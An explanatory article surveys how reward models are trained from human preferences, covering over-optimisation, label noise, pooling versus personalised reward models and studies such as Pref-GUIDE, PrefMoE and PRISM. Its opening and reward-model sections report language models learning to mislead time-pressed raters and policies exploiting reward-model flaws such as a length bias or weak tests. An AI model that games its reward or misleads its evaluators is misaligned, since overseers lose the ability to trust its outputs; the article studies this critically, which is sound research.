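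In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say they built the flaws into the rewards on purpose. They argue that real raters with little time can't check a long article either, and that many training frameworks shorten long inputs. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, objects that the original paper had presented its set-up as ordinary practice. The study did measure higher error rates among raters, and the dispute is about how often normal training would produce them. The reading results are weak evidence on that point, and the programming results are somewhat stronger but come from ten raters.

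### Labels that a program can check

For some requests, a program can supply the preference label. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, describes how to do this for instructions about form. The language model answers "Describe the ocean" twice, once with an added instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without. A few lines of code confirm that the first answer has no capitals, and that answer becomes the preferred one. Solutions to math problems can be labeled the same way, with a correct solution preferred to an incorrect one.

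Lambert reports that in such narrow domains these pairs can work better than pairs ranked by judged quality. They also cost almost nothing. He describes a typical contract for human data as worth about $500,000, and the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want.

A label assigned by code reflects only what the code checks. If it checks only for lowercase, a dull description of the ocean in lowercase beats a beautiful one with a capital letter. Wen and colleagues' reading model had a similar limitation when trained on correctness, choosing better answers but explaining them badly. Lay raters are most useful for judging the part of an answer that no program can score.

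### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out labels and report the share it predicts correctly. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it measures how well the model predicts those labels, while users care about the answers of the policy trained with the model.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward that better predicted raters' verdicts did less to improve correctness. The reward for passing two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another, while full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. Yet training on the two-test reward left correctness almost unchanged, and training on full correctness raised it.

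Noise in the labels also makes accuracy harder to interpret. In the calculation above, each labeller picked the better summary 83% of the time, so a reward model that always picked it would match only 83% of individual labels. A model that had also learned a bias common to the labellers could match more of the labels but be worse for training a policy.

Accuracy also depends on which answers are in the test. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives higher scores to answers with invented quotations, and 1 answer in 40 contains one. Only about 5% of random pairs include such an answer, so the model could misrank all of those pairs and still reach 95% accuracy. But a policy trained on its scores will invent quotations more and more often, until nearly every answer contains one.

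Stiennon and colleagues limited this drift with a penalty:

reward = score − β · ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the original model)

The main runs used a penalty coefficient, β, of 0.05. If training makes a summary 100 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 100, or 0.23. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the summaries the reward model was trained on.

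"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" trained policies against an earlier version of its reward model, varying β to change how strongly each was optimised, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, they got worse even as their predicted scores kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. All these policies were trained against the same reward model, so its accuracy on held-out labels was the same for the best policy as for the worst.

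A reward model that agrees with people well on average can still do worse on particular kinds of comparison. When people made small edits to improve a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the figures were 62.6% and 76.4%. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, and the trained policies wrote longer ones. After Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, though people still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

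Measurements taken before training can also be inaccurate afterwards. ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from models trained only by imitation. On pairs from the model trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than guessing. The learned reward models agreed with labellers on 62% of those pairs.

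Collecting new ratings of the finished policy is a better test than measuring held-out accuracy, and in the summary experiment it exposed the over-optimised policies. It works only if the raters can see what went wrong. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had no part in training the model, but they wrote the same kind of simple tests that its reward was based on, so they accepted more of its faulty programs.

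## One reward model per person or one for the whole crowd

Most of the experiments so far merged everyone's labels into one dataset and trained one reward model on it. Researchers can also train a separate reward model on each person's labels. If a hundred people give 20 labels each, a pooled model learns from 2,000 labels, while each separate model learns from only 20. Pooling also averages out errors that people make independently. But if people want different things, a pooled model has to fit contradictory answers, while separate models can keep the differences.

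### What a vote removes

Suppose three people answer the same query, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three people answer independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With five people, this rises to 90%. A reward model can get a similar benefit without asking several people the same question, because its scores have to fit many people's answers about similar clips, so one person's mistake has little effect.

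Majority voting doesn't help when people make the same errors. If all three people get the same quarter of the queries wrong, perhaps because the camera hides something, the majority is right 75% of the time, just like each person alone. Voting lowers accuracy where most people are more likely to be wrong than right. If three people each independently have a 40% chance of being right on some kind of query, their majority is right only 35% of the time. In Pong, contractors who valued hitting the ball over scoring would have outvoted anyone who watched the score. The fifty-person majority labels for the simulated walker had few careless errors left, yet the policies trained on them still fell well short at standing.

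### What pooling can distort

Errors are only one reason people disagree. Suppose 51% of people rank three behaviours in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. A majority vote on each query puts A first, because 51% of people prefer it to both B and C.

If we instead pool the individual answers, with every pair shown equally often, A wins 51% of its comparisons and B wins 74.5% (49% against A and 100% against C). When all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their share of wins, so it ranks B first. The fitted scores are 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. These scores imply that 67% of people will choose B over A, although only 49% do.

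The model gets this wrong because it gives each behaviour a single score. B's easy wins over C raise B's score, and the model also uses that higher score when it compares B with A. No set of three scores can reproduce the answers of a crowd with two different rankings.

B is a defensible winner, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 49% of people rank A last. Whether pooling has distorted the crowd's preferences depends on how we think a group should decide, but researchers rarely choose that rule deliberately. Christiano and colleagues pooled individual answers, which favours options like B, while Metcalf and colleagues took a vote on each query, which favours options like A. The pooled result also depends on which queries people see. If nobody compared anything with C, A would come first under both rules.

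*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't available to the reward model, such as who is answering. With hidden context, preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. In the example, B gets an average of 1.49 points per voter, A gets 1.02 and C gets 0.49. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does here.

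Borda count also gives too little weight to people who care a great deal, because a person's preference label, like an oracle label, leaves out how much the difference matters. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a minority of low-income students badly need information about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for college. Suppose one student in five values an answer with this information at 10 and a shorter answer without it at 0, while the other four value the first answer at 0 and the shorter one at 1. The answer about grants has a higher average value, 2.0 compared with 0.8, but the shorter answer wins 80% of the comparisons, so a pooled reward model scores it higher. A majority vote would also choose the shorter answer.

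The comparison with elections has limits. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a policy can behave in countless ways and changes as labels arrive. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this distinction to Dai and Fleisig. Also, if all the labellers have the same goal and make only random errors, the best option tends to win most often, so pooling their labels doesn't distort their preferences.

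### Fifty people, fifty reward models

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) is the main experiment with real people that keeps each person's feedback separate. It reused feedback that Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had collected for *GUIDE*, in which 50 adults watched an agent learn and scored it continuously from −1 to 1. The participants had no training in the algorithms or the tasks and received $20 per session. They scored five minutes of a bowling game and ten minutes each of a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. As they did, the agent learned from both their scores and the task's own reward, which it received only at the end of an episode. A reward model then replaced their scores for another 15 to 50 minutes of training.

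In GUIDE, this reward model learned to predict the scores directly. Ji and Chen found that people often gave very different scores to nearly identical clips at different times. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. Standards may also have shifted this way in the walker study.

Nobody in this experiment answered a preference query. Ji and Chen turned the live scores into preferences:

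1. They took ten consecutive clips by one agent, which together cover five seconds.
2. They compared every clip in this window with every other, making 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score became the preferred one, and a difference of less than 5% of the score range became a tie.
3. They moved the window forward by one clip and repeated the comparison.
4. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the pairs from one person.

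The short window protects the labels from changes in a person's standards. If someone scores two clips 0.6 and 0.2 early on but would score them 0.1 and −0.3 later, the preference is the same. Ten minutes of scoring covers about 1,200 clips, which the window turns into about 10,800 pairs. But these pairs contain no more information than the 1,200 scores, and one careless score can affect up to 18 pairs.

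Ji and Chen call this version Pref-GUIDE Individual. In a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, all 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips, including clips that their own evaluators never saw. If 30 models score the first clip higher, 10 score the second higher and 10 score them about equally, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.70. A new reward model then learns from these labels.

The individual reward models worked well only with good evaluators. Ji and Chen singled out the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, whose feedback had worked best in the earlier study. For this group, individual models beat GUIDE's direct score prediction on all three tasks. With all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. The voted rewards gave the best results on every task for both groups.

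The voted rewards also beat a hand-written reward in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, the two tasks that had one. The hand-written reward gave credit for exploring while the target was out of sight and for getting closer once it was visible. The voted rewards therefore guided the agent better than an expert's formula did, but this is a weaker result than matching a policy trained on a complete true reward. Ji and Chen report only learning curves averaged over five runs, not a table of scores, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps.

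Their test of pooling bears most directly on the choice between one reward model and many. They merged the 15 best evaluators' data, trained one reward model on it, and compared it with voting. Voting did better in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The paper is inconsistent about bowling, reporting in one place that voting did better on all three tasks and in another that pooling did better in bowling. Using the share of votes also worked better than a strict majority vote, which turns 0.70 into 1 and so treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one.

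Ji and Chen attribute the poorer results of pooling to conflicting labels for similar clips. Another possible reason is that each pair in the pooled data has a label from one person, while each pair in the voting data has votes from 50 models. Each of those models has already smoothed out some of its own evaluator's errors.

It is less clear that voting filters out poor evaluators. The 15 people with the lowest test scores make up 30% of the group, and their models cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes. The top 15 people's models cast 30% to 31%, so the weaker evaluators' models agreed with the majority almost as often as the stronger ones' did. Voting also worked about equally well for the top 15 and for all 50, which Ji and Chen take as evidence that it dilutes noise. But they describe a method in which all 50 models vote. If all 50 voted in both cases, the two groups' agents learned from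 much the same votes, and similar results would be expected.

Pref-GUIDE Voting keeps people's feedback separate only to combine it better into one shared way of judging clips. That suits a treasure hunt, where everybody wants the agent to find the treasure. The experiment doesn't test what happens when people want different things.

### Disagreement as error

Other papers on mixed annotators differ in how they explain disagreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) treat it as error. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allow for annotators judging by different criteria. Of the four, only *PrefMoE* used labels from real people.

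| Work | Labellers | Why they disagree | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 100 scripted | different kinds of error | one reward |
| Erskine and colleagues | 4 scripted | different error rates | one policy |
| PrefMoE | 100 crowd workers | unknown | one reward with four parts |
| PREC, by Kim, Lee and colleagues | 30 scripted | different goals | 2, 3 or 5 rewards |

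Xue and colleagues gave each of 100 scripted annotators a different mixture of the faults that Lee and colleagues had defined, with up to 20% of each annotator's answers flipped. The annotators otherwise all followed the same true reward.

With these annotators' labels, PEBBLE's return on the simulated walking task fell from about 1,000 with a perfect oracle to roughly half that, and on a four-legged robot it failed to learn a usable policy. With changes by Xue and colleagues, PEBBLE nearly matched the oracle result on the walking task and came close on the four-legged robot.

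The main change is a penalty on the reward model. The model turns each moment of behaviour into a short numerical code, and then turns the code into a reward. The penalty grows as the code moves away from a fixed bell-shaped distribution, which is the same for all behaviour. Treating two moments differently therefore increases the penalty, and a few stray labels may not be enough to outweigh it. Researchers usually keep such penalties small, but here a large one worked best. On a running task, the return was about 200 at a penalty weight of 1, 400 at 10 and nearly 600 at 100. The method also trains several reward models and gives more weight to those whose codes are far from the fixed distribution, on the theory that they have learned something specific about the behaviour.

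The advantage over plain PEBBLE was small with one annotator, clear with ten and large with a hundred. This is encouraging for crowds whose members share a goal, but the method doesn't use the annotators' identities, so it can't distinguish errors from minority preferences and may suppress both.

Erskine and colleagues do use identities. Their four scripted trainers marked single actions as right or wrong, and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The agent also received the task's normal reward, so the feedback only had to supplement it. If C is the probability that a trainer is correct, the trainer's mark counts for

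weight = ln(C / (1 − C))

The weights for the four trainers are 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and −0.85. The last trainer is wrong more often than right, so its marks count in reverse. Suppose the best trainer marks an action as right and the other three mark it as wrong. A majority vote would reject the action. The weighted sum is 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.41 + 0.85 = 1.25, so if right and wrong were equally likely beforehand, the action is right with probability 0.78.

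The agent has to estimate how reliable each trainer is. It starts with a guess, uses the weighted marks and its own experience to estimate which actions are best, checks how often each trainer agrees with those estimates, and repeats. In a small Pacman-like game, agents that estimated reliability did well whether the trainer was right 80% or 20% of the time. Agents that always assumed 80% did slightly better than the others when that was correct, but badly when it was wrong.

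With this method, the agent also asks for feedback on the actions it is least sure about. In a type 1 diabetes simulator, an agent using the method to give insulin kept an adult patient's blood glucose in the healthy range 88.6% of the time during training, compared with 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen actions and 60.6% with no feedback. All three agents stored a separate value for every situation, so the results may not carry over to agents that learn from images.

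Weighting people by reliability makes sense when each query has a correct answer, but it could do harm when the answer is a matter of taste. A person who disagrees with the majority 70% of the time would look like the fourth trainer, and the system would learn to do the opposite of what that person wants.

### Several criteria inside one reward model

PrefMoE was tested on the crowd labels that Uni-RLHF collected for fixed datasets. Its reward model has four parts, called experts, that each score a clip. A separate network, the router, weights the experts differently depending on the clip. One expert might learn to score balance and another forward speed.

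The researchers trained policies offline on the same labels with four kinds of reward model, using five runs each:

| Average score | Plain network | Plain networks with RIME's filter | Transformer | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (6 datasets) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze (2 datasets) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

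The robot-arm labels came from a different group of ten people. The transformer is the same model with one expert. On the walking and running datasets, using two experts instead of one raised its score by 4.2 points, and using four raised it by 6.9.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to differences between annotators. To test this, they varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of labels constant. With 10 annotators, PrefMoE and the transformer did about equally well. With more, the transformer got worse while PrefMoE stayed level. This fits their explanation, but they don't say how they kept the number of labels constant, since 10 of 100 workers would on average have given only 200 of a dataset's 2,000 labels.

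PrefMoE's design also counts against the explanation. Its router takes the clip as input, but not who labelled it, so PrefMoE can apply different criteria to different clips but makes the same prediction for two people who give opposite answers to the same query. PrefMoE's experts may therefore help mainly because they make the reward model more flexible.

The scores also call for some caution. On the hopper's replay data, the plain network scored 27.5 in this study and 87.1 in the original Uni-RLHF study, though both used crowd labels from the same project and the same offline algorithm. Differences in implementation can evidently matter far more than the 6.9 points gained from extra experts. The study's text also reports that the plain transformer beat PrefMoE in the medium-sized maze and explains why it should, but its table shows PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4.

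### One reward model per group

PREC is a compromise between a single reward model and one for every person. It sorts people into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one reward model and one policy for each group. Its designers keep the number of groups small because validating a separate policy for each person can be very expensive. In the United States, for example, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, all of which would have to be repeated for every user's policy.

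Kim, Lee and colleagues tested PREC on 30 scripted users, who each weighted three features of a robot's movement differently, such as energy efficiency, posture and a regular gait. Users rated single clips instead of comparing two, marking a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5 and bad otherwise.

Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for efficiency, 0.2 for posture and 0.5 for gait. A user who weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the clip 0.72 overall and labels it good. Another user, who weights them at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, gives it 0.37 and labels it bad. Each label is correct given that user's weights, so a single reward model trained on both users' labels can't match both.

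PREC works in four steps:

1. A network learns to predict how the robot will move next, using everyone's clips but no labels. This gives all the reward models a shared description of movement that wrong labels can't corrupt.
2. Each user joins the group whose reward model best predicts that user's labels.
3. Each group's reward model retrains on its members' labels. Labels from everyone else count for 5% as much, which keeps a small group's model from depending on very few labels.
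4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat eight times, and then an offline algorithm trains a policy for each group.

Finding a person's group takes far fewer labels than learning that person's reward from scratch. Suppose one group's model gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.8 on average, and another group's gives them 0.6. After ten labels, the first group is about 18 times as likely to be the right one, since (0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 18. The user can then benefit from the rest of the group's labels.

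The users were scripts, so the researchers could calculate how satisfied each one was with the policy it received. On the one-legged Hopper robot, with 10 to 50 labels per user, group models did much better overall than either a pooled model or 30 individual ones. With 500 labels per user, individual models gave the highest average satisfaction. Ten users with 50 labels each have 500 in total, so the crossover is about where one would expect it if a reward model for this robot needs a few hundred labels.

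When labels were scarce, pooling everyone's labels worked surprisingly well for the least satisfied 30% of users. The pooled policy was at least tolerable for most people, while an individual model with ten labels could fail completely. As the number of labels per user rose from 100 to 500, the pooled model's result for this group fell sharply. The researchers attribute this to the growing number of conflicting labels.

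The experiments also tested Xue and colleagues' method, adapted to good and bad marks. It tended to do better than plain pooling but worse than PREC, presumably because it was designed to suppress errors and these users had different goals. The advantage of grouping users mostly persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But PREC hasn't yet been tested on real users, who may not fall into neat groups and whose preferences may not depend on three features that a programmer can write down.

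### Right answers and matters of taste

Some requests to a language model have one correct answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", while others, such as a request for a poem, have many good ones. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how a pooled reward model handles both kinds, using 150 pairs of answers from six public datasets. For each pair, three annotators estimated how many of ten people would prefer each answer, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction.

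The correlation was 0.80 for the 44 pairs with one correct answer and 0.57 for the 106 with several, which are matters of taste. The average error was also larger on matters of taste, at 0.26 compared with 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the correlation wasn't lower only because people may divide more evenly on such questions, which would leave less variation to predict. On matters of taste from the two datasets that the reward model hadn't trained on, the correlation was only 0.25. Three people's guesses about a crowd are a rough standard, so these figures are better evidence that there is a difference than of how large it is.

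Padmakumar and colleagues then trained the reward model to account for how controversial each pair is. A language model cast ten simulated votes on each training pair, and the target gap between the two answers' scores was wide when the vote was one-sided and narrow when it was close. The target for an 8–2 vote, for example, was 0.6 times the target for a unanimous vote. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on pairs with several good answers and hardly changed on the others. Although the reward model can better predict that 60% of people will like an answer, it is still a pooled model and can't identify the other 40%.

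To learn individual tastes, researchers need to know who gave each label. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers and linked every rating to the rater's anonymous ID and profile. The workers talked with language models, often about values or controversial topics, and rated the answers. They received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, whereas the instructions in the robot and Atari studies gave everyone the same goal.

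Pooled models predict PRISM labels only moderately well. For *PEBS* (2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labels from 1,113 people and tested it on 278 others. It predicted 64.0% of their choices, about three points more than a model with 0.5 billion parameters. For *P-GenRM* (2026), researchers tested pooled models on versions of PRISM and Chatbot Arena prepared for personalisation:

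| Pooled model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 63.4% | 71.1% |

The larger model did better on Chatbot Arena but not on PRISM. Disagreement between people would explain this. If 64% of people prefer one answer and 36% the other, a model that isn't told who is choosing can't predict more than 64% of the choices correctly, however large it is. But the limit would be the same if each person chose at random with those odds, and personalisation wouldn't raise it then.

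Knowing who gave a label doesn't guarantee better predictions either. On PRISM, the smaller pooled model appears to rank second among the methods that *P-GenRM* compares, ahead of most personalised ones.

The choice of test questions also affects the comparison. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduced a benchmark that keeps only people with at least five labelled pairs, requests that a language model considers suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five AI judges disagree. The benchmark includes 723 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena. The filters select the cases where a pooled model is most likely to fail, so the results show whether personalisation helps when people's tastes differ, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

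### How many labels each person has to give

The PRISM data used for *PEBS* has about 19 preference pairs per person, far fewer than the hundreds that an individual reward model needed in the PREC experiments. Personalised reward models for language therefore learn mostly from other people's preferences.

*PEBS* does this with shrinkage, a statistical method that pulls each person's estimate towards the average, and requires at least six observations per person. In its textbook form, the weight on a person's own data is

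n / (n + k)

where n is the number of observations and k is larger when people's answers are noisy or when people differ little from one another. If k is 12, someone with 6 observations gets a weight of 0.33 and someone with 60 gets 0.83. The estimate thus moves gradually from the crowd's average to the person's own, so nobody has to choose between the two in advance.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) looks for a shared reward model that can quickly adapt to a new person. In its tests on Reddit post summaries, each person whose data helped train the shared model contributed 100 or 150 pairs, and each new person contributed 50. On PRISM, it used all the available labels because each person had so few.

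These are the numbers of labels the methods use, and learning a person's preferences may take more or fewer. Six labels can't establish much. A person with no preference about length would pick the shorter answer in at least five of six comparisons 11% of the time, but in at least 17 of 20 only about once in 780 tries. So 20 labels can reveal one strong, simple taste, but a preference that depends on the topic, such as wanting short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, needs enough labels on each topic.
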